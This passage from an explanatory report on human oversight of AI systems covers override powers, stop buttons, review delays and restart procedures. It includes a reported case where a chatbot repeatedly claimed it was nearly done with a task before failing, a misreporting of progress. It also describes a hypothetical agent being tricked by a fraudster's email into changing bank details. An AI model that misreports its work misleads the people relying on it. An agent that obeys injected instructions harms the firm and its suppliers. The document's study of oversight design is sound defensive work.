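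People can also adopt a system without following it. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) report a paid experiment in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, in which pairs of participants acted as competing firms over five games. Some could hand their pricing to an algorithm that kept prices high if both firms used it. On average, 53 per cent did so when they had to accept its prices, and 82 per cent when they could override them. But adoption fell with experience in both groups, and people with an override often used it to undercut their rivals. By the last game, prices were lower than among participants with no algorithm. A company that counted how many staff had switched on its AI agent would overestimate how many were taking the agent's advice.

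The wholesaler's treasurer would probably also be more willing to use an agent's cash-flow forecasts if she could alter them by a few per cent. But small adjustments wouldn't protect the company's payments, because a clerk who could change an amount by only 2 per cent couldn't stop a theft.

None of these experiments gave people a stop button. Someone who can adjust forecasts does so all day, while a stop button may go unused for a year. The button might reassure people, or remind them that the agent could go badly wrong.

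### Whether a human in charge seems fairer

A supplier whose invoice the agent rejects cannot stop or override it, but he may care whether a person was involved in the decision. Much of the evidence on this is what people say about automated decisions, which is weaker than evidence of what they do.

Reviews of earlier research suggest that people generally prefer human involvement. In public policy, Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, cites Aoki's finding that people initially trusted an AI system more when told that a human was in the loop. In medicine, Bohlen and colleagues cite Longoni and colleagues' finding that people are often less satisfied with a decision when they learn that an algorithm made it. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, cite research in which adults considered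 AI-supported decisions less fair, particularly when the outcome went against them. They also cite evidence that patients' trust in medical AI depends on the doctors who act as intermediaries.

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a 2026 survey in which Americans were somewhat comfortable with AI having a role in decisions, but not with it having the final say. Three-quarters said employers should disclose when AI evaluates workers or job applicants. These answers concern decisions in general, so they don't show whether a rejected applicant would accept the result more readily, or be less likely to sue, if a manager had signed it.

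Behaviour can differ from opinion even within one group. The vast majority of Sele and Chugunova's participants said a human should almost always monitor algorithmic decisions. Yet when their own bonus depended on accuracy, they chose the algorithm over another person about two-thirds of the time. Someone can consistently prefer a machine's forecast and still want a person to monitor it, but a company that read only the survey answers might expect people to avoid the algorithm.

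The effect of an override on users' trust also depends on who holds it. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas gave 55 Colombian students 30 hypothetical situations and asked whether they would turn to an AI system, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest for guidance. Students who had less trust in people were more likely to choose AI. The sample is small and nobody acted on the advice, but the pattern is plausible. A supplier who suspects the purchasing manager of holding a grudge may not be reassured that the manager can overrule the AI agent.

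### How people interpret a wait

A system's speed also affects trust, though not always in the same direction. In a study by Tan and colleagues, chatbot users often took a wait as a sign of thought, but sometimes found it frustrating.

How people interpret a delay probably depends on what they think the system is doing. If the treasurer asks an agent whether the company should change banks, nine seconds may seem careful, because she expects the question to need some thought. If she asks for today's balance, nine seconds suggests a fault. Her past experience matters too, because a wait that is normal for one program is alarming in one that usually answers at once.

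People who press a stop button are unlikely to interpret a delay as caution. If an AI agent needs 20 seconds to finish its current payment and the screen shows nothing, a finance manager may assume the button is broken and unplug the network cable, which could leave the ledger incomplete. The software should immediately confirm that it received the order, then show how many payments remain.

Such messages help only if they are true. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes an account from an American business owner who asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It told her several times that it had nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. Without those messages, she might have started sooner.

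A developer could also delay every answer by a few seconds to make a system seem more thoughtful. If the answers stayed the same, any extra trust would be unjustified.

### False assurance

An override can also create false assurance, which arises when a nominal power to intervene raises trust without making the system safer. In the third experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had been able to adjust the model had more confidence in it, relative to themselves, than people who had not, although the model was identical. Some of the difference may instead have arisen because the people without control made no forecasts of their own in the first round and so didn't see how large their errors would have been.

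Sele and Chugunova's results are more worrying. People who could adjust the recommendations rated their confidence in their final predictions at 48 out of 100, compared with 41 for those who couldn't. But they were less likely to correct the largest errors than smaller ones, and when they did, they tended to make smaller changes. Their adjustments reduced accuracy, although some of the differences were not statistically significant. Participants received no feedback on their accuracy, so they had little chance to learn that their confidence was misplaced.

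A reviewer may also adopt the system's mistakes. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge defendants with support from what they believed was an AI system, and incorrect support affected their judgements. Outsiders who hear that a person made the final decision may assume that the person decided independently of the system.

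False assurance can even make a system less safe, because other people stop checking. Suppose that the wholesaler's agent makes 40 wrong payments a month, and that suppliers and purchasing staff notice half of them in time to recover the money. The other 20 are lost. The company then announces that a clerk reviews every payment. She catches 14 per cent, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, which leaves 34.4. If everyone else relaxes and now notices only 30 per cent of the rest, the losses are

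40 × 0.86 × 0.70 ≈ 24 payments a month.

The company has added a reviewer and lost four more payments. In this example, the review does more harm than good if the share that others notice falls from 50 per cent to below about 42 per cent. The figures are invented, but a company could estimate the real ones by recording who first reports each error.

### Designing for distrust

Laux argues that organisations should assume human overseers will fail, and build their institutions accordingly. Overseers may lack the skill or have the wrong incentives, as when a manager rewards a clerk for clearing the queue. This applies both to people who can change a decision before it takes effect and to those who check it afterwards.

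He borrows the idea from democratic theory. Piotr Sztompka, a sociologist, described a paradox in which democracies earn trust by institutionalising distrust. Citizens can reasonably trust a government partly because its design doesn't rely on officials being honest. Laux derives six principles for overseeing AI. They apply mainly to public bodies, but a private company could adapt them. For the invented wholesaler, they might produce these rules:

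| Laux's principle | Possible rule at the wholesaler |
|---|---|
| Justification | The clerk records a reason for each approval or refusal of a held payment |
| Periodical mandates | Her authority to approve expires after six months unless the company renews it |
| Collective decisions | Two people must approve a first payment above $50,000 |
| Limited competence of institutions | She can hold or refuse a payment but can't change the account number |
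| Justiciability and accountability | A supplier can take a refusal to someone outside the accounts team |
| Transparency | The company publishes the share of test errors its reviewers catch |

The last rule does most to prevent false assurance. Suppliers who know that reviewers catch 14 per cent of test errors have a reason to keep checking their own accounts, while a figure of 80 per cent would give their trust some basis. The company also has a reason to improve a low figure, because publishing it would be embarrassing.

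These safeguards have drawbacks. Two approvers take twice as much staff time, and each may rely on the other to read the invoice. Laux accepts that institutionalised distrust can't guarantee risk-free AI systems. He was also writing about drafts of the EU's AI Act, before legislators had agreed on the final text.

An opposing argument is that visible human control is valuable even if it catches few errors. Laux himself lists dignity, legitimacy, accountability and autonomy among the reasons for human oversight. A person who loses a benefit may want someone to hear her case and answer for the decision, even if the result doesn't change. Research on football refereeing, cited by Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas, found that adults trusted human and robot referees about equally but preferred the humans. Expected accuracy therefore can't fully explain their preference.

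This is a good reason to keep a person involved, sometimes even if decisions are slightly worse as a result, but it doesn't justify telling people that the person makes the system safer. A benefits office could honestly say that an official will listen, explain the decision and take responsibility for it. If it says that the official checks every decision for errors, it should have evidence that she finds them. The official also needs the authority to change decisions, because claimants who discover that she lacks it will probably feel deceived.

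### What opinion polls asked

Polls in 2026 found considerable public support for pausing AI development, which is different from stopping a system already in use. In a September poll by Politico, which Klaassen and Frazier cite, half of US adults said AI development should be paused, and six in ten thought there was at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity. Pausing development means not building more powerful systems, so someone could favour it and still object if her bank switched off its chatbot.

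Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported another poll in which more than two-thirds of US voters agreed with a proposal in Congress to pause AI development until safeguards were in place and to ban superintelligence completely. Because the proposal combines two measures, the result doesn't show how many people would support either one alone.

In the Rutgers survey, 59 per cent favoured strict regulation of AI because of its risks, while 25 per cent preferred minimal regulation to encourage innovation. These results may help a government judge whether voters would accept new stop powers, but they don't show whether people would trust a particular system more if they knew someone could halt it.

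### Measuring the effect

To learn how an override or delay affects people's reliance on a system, a company has to watch whether they use it. Suppose the developer of the invoice agent plans to hold unusual payments for an hour, and worries that the hold will put users off. Now, 60 per cent of new users return within a month. The developer wants to know whether the hold would reduce this to 55 per cent.

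It could introduce the hold for a randomly chosen half of its new users and compare the two groups. The required number in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ (0.60 − 0.55)² ≈ 1,530.

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent when the hold has no effect. The 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The terms in the second bracket measure how much each group's result varies by chance. The formula divides by the square of the fall, so detecting a larger drop, to 50 per cent, would take only about 385 people per group.

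Small experiments can provide convincing evidence of large effects but little information about modest ones. To test adjustability, Bohlen and colleagues compared groups of about 90 people, enough for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of around 20 points. They could detect the effect of letting people adjust forecasts, but an experiment of that size would usually miss a 5-point fall in repeat use.

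The developer will need more people if it assigns whole companies to each version, because colleagues influence one another. The usual correction multiplies the sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of users per company and ρ measures how alike colleagues are. With ten users per company and a ρ of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.45, and each group needs about 2,220 people. The wholesaler could not run this test alone, but a developer with hundreds of customers could.

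Repeat use isn't enough, because people may rely on a system too much. Suppose 10 per cent of the agent's proposals are wrong. Without the hold, clerks accept 90 per cent of the correct proposals and 80 per cent of the wrong ones. With the hold, they accept 88 per cent of the correct proposals and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. Overall acceptance falls from 89 to 82 per cent, which might look like a loss of trust, but the share of proposals that clerks handle correctly rises from 83 to 86 per cent. The developer can distinguish a loss of trust from this improvement only by planting errors or auditing a sample.

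A survey would be much cheaper than observing behaviour, but stated trust is a poor substitute. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed research on automation and found that people's trust in it correlated only weakly, on average, with how much they depended on it.

People's use of automation can also depend on the type of task and their workload. In a US Army study, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 military aviators worked on four simulated tasks at once and could switch on automation for each. Neither their general trust in technology nor their trust in this system predicted whether they used it. They handed over some kinds of task more than others, and were more likely to follow a prompt to use the automation when their workload was high. With only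 17 people, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of trust.

Trust seems to predict how much people say they would delegate to an AI system. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) had 56 engineering students inspect an AI system's answers to questions about seven short videos. After each one, the students rated their trust from 0 to 4 and said whether, for a similar task, they would reject the AI's help, use it and check the result, or delegate the task completely. When a student's trust was one point higher than usual, the odds of choosing a more hands-off option were about 15 times as high.

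Even when they rated their trust high, at 3 or 4, students chose to keep control 79 per cent of the time, usually by checking the result. But they were predicting their own behaviour, seconds after rating their trust, and might act differently with a deadline approaching.

Some people keep using systems they don't trust at all. Beacock and colleagues studied 51 daily chatbot users and found that errors rarely changed the habits of people who felt that AI made them more capable. An American medical student who had received a false figure while seeking investment advice told the researchers, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place." A survey would have recorded very low trust, and the developer might have wrongly expected him to stop using the chatbot.

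Surveys can still help explain a change seen in the logs. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes a three-item trust scale whose scores changed when researchers varied how trustworthy a system was, so a short questionnaire can detect a change in attitude. If repeat use fell by 5 points after the developer introduced the hold, the questionnaire could help show whether users had lost confidence in the agent or were just missing their Friday payment deadlines.

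## Setting the length of a delay and what happens when it ends

Holding unusual payments for an hour is an arbitrary choice unless the developer knows what someone could find out in an hour. The length also means little until the other terms are settled. Whoever designs a delay has to decide:

- who can trigger it
- how long it lasts
- whether they can renew it
- whether they have to give reasons
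- who can lift it early
- what happens by default when it expires

Designers of a delay must also choose what it blocks and when it starts. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong by annawang (2026), proposes that AI companies test each new model for a fixed number of days before using it internally for anything else. The delay would start when the company files a hash, a short code that identifies the exact version of the model, with an auditor. This would prevent the company from starting the delay with one version and then using another.

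The starting point of the delay matters at the wholesaler too. Suppose the agent requests a payment on Monday and the purchasing manager objects on Thursday. If her five working days run from the request, she has two left. If they run from her objection, the supplier may wait until the following Thursday for payment.

Programmers have recently had to make these choices for software packages, the ready-made code that their programs download. An attacker who takes over an author's account can publish a malicious version, and other people's computers may install it within minutes. *Cool down before you install* (Shibata, 2026) describes how Bundler, which installs packages for the Ruby language, responds to this threat with a "cooldown" that ignores any version that has been public for less than a chosen number of days. The Rust language is adding a similar wait, and *Dependency cooldowns in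 rust* (ekse, 2026) shows that a user can lift it early with a single setting.

Both tools go ahead when they can't apply the rule. Bundler accepts a version whose publication date it can't find, and older copies of Rust's installer print a warning and install the package anyway. This keeps old projects working, but a company that believes it has a seven-day wait may have none.

### How a temporary hold becomes a permanent one

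If the purchasing manager can renew her five-day hold whenever it expires, she can block a payment permanently without ever having to say that the supplier won't be paid or defend that decision. To keep the veto suspensive, the company must limit the total delay as well as the length of each hold. Allowing only one renewal, for example, would limit the delay to ten working days.

People can also get round a limit on the total delay. If a clerk cancels the payment and re-enters it, the software may treat it as new and restart the clock. If four managers can each impose a five-day hold, they can do so in turn and keep a supplier waiting for four weeks. The limit should therefore apply to the underlying debt, regardless of who objects or how many times the payment is entered.

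Even a single hold can be an absolute veto if it outlasts the action's deadline. A five-day hold on a deposit due in three days loses the company the contract, whatever happens when the hold expires. For urgent payments, someone other than the manager who imposed the hold should have the power to lift it early.

### The House of Lords

The House of Lords, the unelected chamber of the UK Parliament, has had a suspensive veto since 1911, meaning it can delay most bills but not block them. Before then, it could reject any bill outright. The Parliament Act 1911 removed that power for most bills after the Lords blocked the Liberal government's budget in 1909. The Lords kept a full veto over a few, including any bill to extend a Parliament beyond five years.

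Under the present rules, the elected House of Commons passes a bill and sends it to the Lords at least a month before the parliamentary session ends. If the Lords reject it, the Commons can pass the same bill again in the next session, as long as at least a year has passed since the bill's second reading, its first main debate in the Commons. If the Lords reject it again, the bill goes to the monarch for assent without their agreement. Failing to pass a bill counts as rejecting it, so the Lords can't lengthen the delay by doing nothing. Bills that deal only with tax and spending can become law without the Lords' consent after a month.

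The year starts at the bill's second reading in the Commons, before the bill reaches the Lords. If the bill then spends five months in the Commons, the Lords receive it with about seven months left.

The 1911 Act originally let the Lords delay a bill for two years, spread over three sessions. No Parliament could last more than five years, so a government that introduced a bill in its last two years might lose an election before the delay ran out. Clement Attlee's Labour government feared that the Lords would use this to stop it nationalising the iron and steel industry, so it proposed what became the Parliament Act 1949, which cut the delay to one year and two sessions. The Lords rejected that bill, and the government used the 1911 Act to pass it.

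Governments have rarely needed the procedure. Only seven acts became law this way between 1911 and 2004, the last of them a ban on hunting with dogs. This could mean that the Lords' power hardly matters, or that ministers compromise to avoid losing a year. The political scientists Meg Russell and Maria Sciara found that ministers eventually accepted about four in ten of the government's defeats in the Lords between 1999 and 2006.

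The threat of delay can't explain all of these concessions. Ministers may have accepted a change because it improved the bill, because their own MPs wanted it, or because the session was running out of time. On the other hand, a count of defeats leaves out the concessions ministers made beforehand to avoid defeat. The research shows that a chamber with little more than a power of delay can win changes, but not how many of those changes resulted from the threat of a year's delay.

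A hold at the wholesaler might work similarly. A treasurer who knows that the purchasing manager can delay a disputed payment has a reason to call her before approving it. If the company counts only the holds she imposes, it may conclude the power is useless and abolish it. The comparison has limits, because ministers and peers bargain in public over hundreds of bills, while the treasurer may simply resent the manager.

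### Fixed clocks and who sets them

The Lords' delay starts with an objection, but other delays apply to every case. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes such a delay for AI companies, to prevent a new model from immediately speeding up the development of its successor. His proposal can be compared with the wait before large US mergers, the review of AI models that President Trump ordered in June 2026, and the shorter wait that Anthropic has imposed on itself.

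| Clock | What the time is for | Who chose the length | If the time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US merger review, 30 days | Examining a merger before the companies combine | Congress | The merger may go ahead |
| US review of AI models, up to 30 days | Testing a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks | The White House, after lobbying | The developer may release the model to trusted partners |
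| Amodei's proposal, 60 to 90 days at first | Slowing the use of AI to improve AI | Amodei suggests it, but legislators would decide | The developer may use the model in AI research |
| Anthropic's own wait, 14 days | The same | Anthropic | The same |

Congress introduced the merger wait in the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 because it is very hard to separate two companies once they have merged staff, factories and accounts. The companies notify the two federal antitrust agencies and wait 30 days, or 15 if one is making a cash offer to the other's shareholders. The agencies can end the wait early if they see no problem, or demand more documents if they are worried. If they demand more, the wait continues until 30 days after the companies have substantially complied. This can take many months, but the companies partly control how long. The agencies can't renew the wait indefinitely, and if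 they still object when it ends, they have to go to court.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the executive order of 2 June published in the Federal Register, directs officials to design a voluntary scheme for AI models. Developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order sets no waiting period before public release, and it rules out using the scheme to create a compulsory licence.

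An unsigned draft of the executive order allowed 90 days for the review, according to LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. Technology companies reportedly pushed for 14, according to The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order*. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), citing an unnamed source, attributes the final figure to David Sacks, an adviser to Trump and formerly his head of AI policy. The number looks more like the result of a negotiation than an estimate of how long the tests take. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) warns that the review may be too short to identify risks and that developers may decline to take part.

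Outsiders can't easily judge whether 30 days is enough. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that officials finished the detailed scheme in August but had not released it by 10 September. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered. It is also unclear how much choice a company has when a delay is called "voluntary". OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 under protest that summer, although Perez points out that the delay rested only on voluntary agreements.

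Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would apply to any model significantly more capable than earlier ones, and an agency could extend it substantially. Anthropic's own wait is much shorter, at 14 days, though Amodei said the company might lengthen it. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) links the difference to investor pressure to keep up with rivals. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks 14 days is far too short. Even if AI needed six more generations to become extremely dangerous, as he assumes for the sake of argument, six such waits would add up to only 84 days.

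The real effect would probably be smaller still, because a company can continue its research with the previous model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested these waits in a mathematical model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. These delays are longer than a single wait because the rule applies to successive models, but research slows only a little during each wait because the older model is only slightly worse.

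Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the forecasting group's own estimates. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians from very wide ranges, and they don't independently support Gould and Bostock's estimates because both come from the same group's modelling.

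Lifland's estimates show that a delay's effect depends heavily on what it blocks. Anthropic also postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, and said it would wait longer if its safety work wasn't satisfactory by January. According to Lifland's modelling, this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks that is a slight underestimate. A 14-day wait before each new model could assist with research, if Anthropic kept it up, would delay the automation of AI research by about two weeks. The shorter wait has more effect because it applies to every new model and holds back research assistance, which speeds up all the other steps.

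### What silence means

If nobody decides before the delay ends, silence can count as approval or refusal. In US merger review, it means the companies may go ahead. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, silence on a company's appeal would count as refusal. In France, two months' silence from a public authority used to count as refusal of an application, but a 2013 law made it count as approval in many cases, with a long list of exceptions.

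If silence counts as approval, the reviewer is under pressure to act before the deadline, because otherwise the request goes through. This protects applicants from a slow or hostile office. If silence counts as refusal, the pressure falls on the applicant, and an office can refuse a request without explanation by not responding.

Approving or refusing payments by default when a delay ends doesn't make up for a shortage of staff. Suppose 26 held payments reach the purchasing manager each week and she has time to examine 20. Approving the rest by default lets six payments a week go out unexamined, while refusing them leaves six suppliers unpaid, most of whom have probably done nothing wrong.

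Approval by silence also invites abuse. A fraudster could fill the manager's queue with dozens of slightly odd invoices so that the one he wants paid is approved before the manager reads it. AI makes this easier because an agent can produce invoices faster than staff can read them.

The wholesaler could choose its default according to which mistake is harder to undo. A payment to changed bank details should lapse if nobody has checked it, while one for a routine order of saucepans should go out. The software should also record whether anyone opened the invoice, because a manager's silence is some evidence that it is genuine only if she has read it and found nothing wrong.

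An expired case can be sent to a deputy, but the deputy may not answer either, so the system still needs a default that either sends the payment or lets it lapse. Orders that stop a whole system also need a default. None of the forty AI laws, standards and policies that Perez examined fully specifies when a halted system may resume, so a halt could continue because nobody is responsible for ending it.

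### A formula for the length

Suppose the developer of the invoice agent has a new version ready for hundreds of customers. Let p be the probability that it has a serious flaw and L the loss if the flaw goes live unnoticed, so the expected loss is pL. Reviewers would take s days on average to find the flaw, and each day of delay costs c, mainly in savings customers would have made with the new version.

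If the reviewers are equally likely to find the flaw on any day, provided they haven't found it already, the chance that they find it within T days is 1 − e^(−T/s), where e is about 2.718. The expected net gain from waiting T days is then

pL × (1 − e^(−T/s)) − cT.

The value of one more day is (pL/s) × e^(−T/s). It falls as T grows, because it becomes less and less likely that there is still a flaw to find. The developer should stop waiting when one more day is worth only what it costs:

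(pL/s) × e^(−T/s) = c, which rearranges to T = s × ln(pL/(cs)).

If pL is $500,000, s is 10 days and c is $20,000, then

T = 10 × ln(500,000 ÷ 200,000) = 10 × ln 2.5 ≈ 9.2 days.

In that time, reviewers have a 60 per cent chance of finding a flaw if there is one. The wait prevents an expected loss of $300,000 and costs about $183,000, so the developer gains about $117,000. A 30-day wait would raise the chance to 95 per cent and prevent about $475,000 in expected losses, but it would cost $600,000, leaving the developer $125,000 worse off. In this example, any wait longer than about 22 days costs more than the losses it is expected to prevent.

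If pL is less than c × s, the formula gives a negative number. This means the developer shouldn't wait at all, because even the first day of review would find too little to justify the delay.

The developer will probably know s only roughly, but this uncertainty has a limited effect. For given values of pL and c, the best wait is never longer than pL/(ec), which is also about 9.2 days here. If reviewers took 2 days on average to find a flaw, the best wait would be 5 days. If they took 20, it would be 4.5 days, because slow reviewers find too little each day to justify the cost of a longer wait. A 30-day wait at $20,000 a day would be justified only if the expected loss were at least $1.6 million, whatever the value of s.

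Higher stakes lengthen the wait slowly. If flaws take 10 days to find on average (s = 10), a loss ten times as large adds only 23 days. Someone who would wait 90 days must then think the stakes are about 400 times as high, relative to the downside of waiting, as someone who would wait 30. If s is 30 days, the stakes need to be only about seven times as high. A dispute over 30 or 90 days for AI models should therefore be largely about how quickly testers find problems, which they could measure.

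### Where the formula goes wrong

Some tests give no information until they finish. Suppose only a full monthly reconciliation of the accounts, which takes 20 days, would reveal the flaw. A developer who waits 9.2 days spends $183,000 and learns nothing. Waiting the full 20 days costs $400,000 and prevents the whole expected loss of $500,000. For such a test, the developer should either wait until it ends or not delay at all.

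Problems that appear only gradually pose a similar difficulty. annawang expects more capable models to have faults that are harder to bring out in a short test, such as those that arise when many agents work together, during long tasks, or when a model remembers earlier work. annawang would start with a 10-day wait and might raise it to 90 days.

The formula also holds only if reviewers start at once and work at a steady pace. People often use whatever time they have. If reviewers with a 30-day deadline don't open the file until day 21, they do about nine days' work and prevent about $300,000 in losses, but the delay still costs $600,000. The developer loses $300,000 instead of $125,000. Asking for early findings on day three would show whether anyone had begun. Reviewers could also be allowed to finish early, as the merger agencies can, although the companies waiting will then press them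 to hurry.

A delay is useful only if someone checks for problems during it. Package cooldowns work because security researchers and automatic scanners examine new releases while cautious companies wait to install them. If nobody examined the releases, a seven-day cooldown would only postpone the damage from a malicious version.

The harm caused by waiting can also vary greatly from day to day and from case to case. Jurković (2026), in *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old*, describes a company that makes most new packages wait seven days. In the first twelve days, its software blocked 71 downloads, and those he looked at were normal releases. If the rest were normal too, it blocked about six downloads a day needlessly. Most of these blocks probably did little harm, since programmers could keep using last week's version. But if a new version repairs a security hole that attackers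 are already using, a seven-day wait may do serious harm, and someone should be able to let the new version through at once.

Delayed changes can also accumulate. In *The Freeze Paradox* (QCon San Francisco, 2026), two Netflix employees criticise the habit of halting all software changes after a failure. Security repairs have to wait, and when the freeze ends, all the postponed changes go in together. If ten changes a day build up for nine days, engineers face 90 on the tenth and have a much harder time working out which one broke something. A company can reduce this problem by releasing the backlog in small batches, but some changes then wait even longer.

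The best length of a delay, like the decision to stop a system, depends on whose losses count. If the developer in the example counted only the fifth of the loss that it would bear, pL would fall to $100,000, and under the formula it should not wait at all. This may help explain why technology companies wanted 14 days rather than the 90 that officials had drafted, although the companies may also have known more about how long the tests take.

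Finally, the formula applies only if the purpose of the delay is to find something. Amodei's wait is partly a speed limit, so he wants the slowdown that the formula treats as a drawback. Whether 60 days is right then depends on how much slower AI research should go. Lifland and Amodei could agree on every number in the formula and still want very different waits. Lifland wants a longer one because he thinks it would take many years to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe, while Amodei thinks that pausing development is neither feasible nor desirable.

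### Short and renewable, or long and fixed

A short delay that reviewers can renew lets them act on what they learn. In the developer's example, after 9.2 days without signs of trouble, the remaining expected loss is about $200,000 and another day's review is worth exactly what it costs, so the developer should release the new version. If the reviewers have instead found a suspicious pattern in the logs that raises the remaining expected loss to $600,000, the formula gives a further delay of 10 × ln 3, or about 11 days.

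If one release in five shows such a pattern, the average wait is 9.2 + 0.2 × 11, or about 11.4 days, and costs $227,000. Making every release wait 20 days would give the suspicious ones the same scrutiny but cost about $400,000. Short periods also force someone to look at the case again, whereas people can forget about a long one.

The argument for a long fixed period is that each renewal gives managers another chance to give in to commercial pressure. Suppose a dangerous model needs 60 days of testing, and the law provides for it in six periods of ten days. If managers resist the pressure nine times out of ten, the chance that they renew the delay all five times is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. A 60-day rule sets the length once, before anyone knows which company's model will be delayed. Companies can still lobby against the rule itself, as they did over the executive order, but not against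 its application to each new model.

A fixed delay is also easier to plan around. A supplier who knows that payment will take 30 days can arrange a loan, but one who is told five days, and then another five, may keep expecting the money any day and arrange nothing. However, a long delay gives people more reason to bypass it, as the French king's vetoes did in 1792.

Short renewable periods seem better when reviewers are likely to see early signs of trouble and each day is expensive, as with most holds on payments. Long fixed periods are better when the test has a known length or the purpose is to slow things down. A fixed period can still have a narrow exception. annawang would let an auditor release one named version of a model early to deal with a specific emergency, such as another model already causing damage. A public body would then have to confirm or cancel the decision.

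For the wholesaler, the purchasing manager might be allowed to hold a payment for five working days if she writes down her reason. She could renew the hold once, for up to five more days, but only with new evidence and the finance manager's agreement. The finance manager could also lift the hold early. When the hold ended, the payment would go to the supplier's usual account. If the account details had changed and nobody had confirmed them, the payment would lapse instead, and the supplier would get a call the same day.

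## Carrying out a pause and restarting the system

A hold on one payment ends with a transfer or a phone call, but when a company halts a whole agent, someone has to find the fault, keep the bills paid in the meantime and decide when the agent is fit to run again. Rules for AI barely cover this stage, but Perez finds an established sequence for it in aviation, where regulators detect a problem, ground the aircraft, investigate, require a fix, check it and then let flights resume under conditions. A company can follow much the same sequence with an AI system, adding steps for the people who depend on it.

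Suppose a clerk at the wholesaler notices that the invoice agent has paid two suppliers into bank accounts opened last week. The finance manager first phones one of the suppliers to confirm that something is wrong. While he waits for an answer, he may settle on a reassuring explanation. At DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, operators saw high-pressure alarms and attributed them to a long-standing problem with condensation. The real cause was a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers. The manager should therefore set himself a deadline, and halt the payments if he can't reach the supplier within ten minutes.

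He then chooses the narrowest measure that works. Only about 6 of the agent's 400 daily payments go to new or changed accounts, so he can block those and let the rest through. If someone may have altered the supplier records, he has to halt everything. Narrow measures can work even on a very large scale. When the US recalled two million Teslas over their steering software in 2023, Tesla sent an update that added driver alerts and restrictions, and the cars stayed on the road.

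Next, he tells the people affected what has stopped, what still works and when they will hear more. Silence can cause harm even if the stop succeeds. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage of a London Underground train at Holland Park station. Passengers pulled the alarm, saw little or no response and couldn't open the doors, so about thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. In a similar incident at Clapham Common in 2023, about 100 of an estimated 500 passengers let themselves out. The alarm worked both times, but nobody told the passengers that the driver had received it.

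During a pause, essential work has to move to a fallback, such as staff doing it by hand. Suppose a manager halts an AI agent that handles 400 payments a day, and each payment takes three minutes by hand. Processing all of them would take 20 hours of staff time, but if only 50 are due within two days, those would take two and a half hours. Staff need a list of due dates that they can read without the agent so they know which 50 to process.

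They also need to know which safeguards stopped along with the agent. In July 2013, an engineer parked a crude oil train on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The air brakes helping to hold it needed a running locomotive. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The brakes slowly lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town and killed 47 people. If the wholesaler's agent also checks for duplicate invoices, every payment that staff make by hand while it is paused will go out without that check.

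Preserving evidence should start as soon as the system halts, although most descriptions of the work list it fifth. Perez warns that cutting the power can corrupt the logs, and an engineer who begins repairs too soon may overwrite the only record of who changed the account numbers. Staff should copy the logs, the invoices the agent read, its instructions and the exact version of the model.

The fix has to remove the cause of the failure. If a fraudster's email led the agent to change the bank details, recovering the two payments doesn't prevent another email from doing the same. Someone other than the engineer who wrote the fix should then test the repaired agent on the saved invoices and a few hundred ordinary ones, to see whether it refuses the bad payments and still makes the good ones.

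A restart in stages limits the damage if the fix has failed. Suppose the fault affected one payment in 100. If it remains, the chance of n correct payments in a row is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent after about 300 payments. With a person checking each payment, this takes 15 days at 20 payments a day and three days at 100 a day. The number needed is roughly 3 divided by the fault rate, so a fault in one payment in 10,000 would require 30,000 correct payments to reach the same threshold. For rare faults, the company learns much more by rerunning the original incident than by waiting.

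Finally, the company publishes an account of what went wrong, who lost money, what has changed and what it still doesn't know. The account is more convincing if the manager wrote down the restart conditions on the day he ordered the stop, because readers can then check whether the company met them.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from every customer and restored them about two and a half weeks later. The two share an underlying model. Anthropic released Fable to the public on 9 June with filters that block dangerous requests about cybersecurity. It gave Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems.

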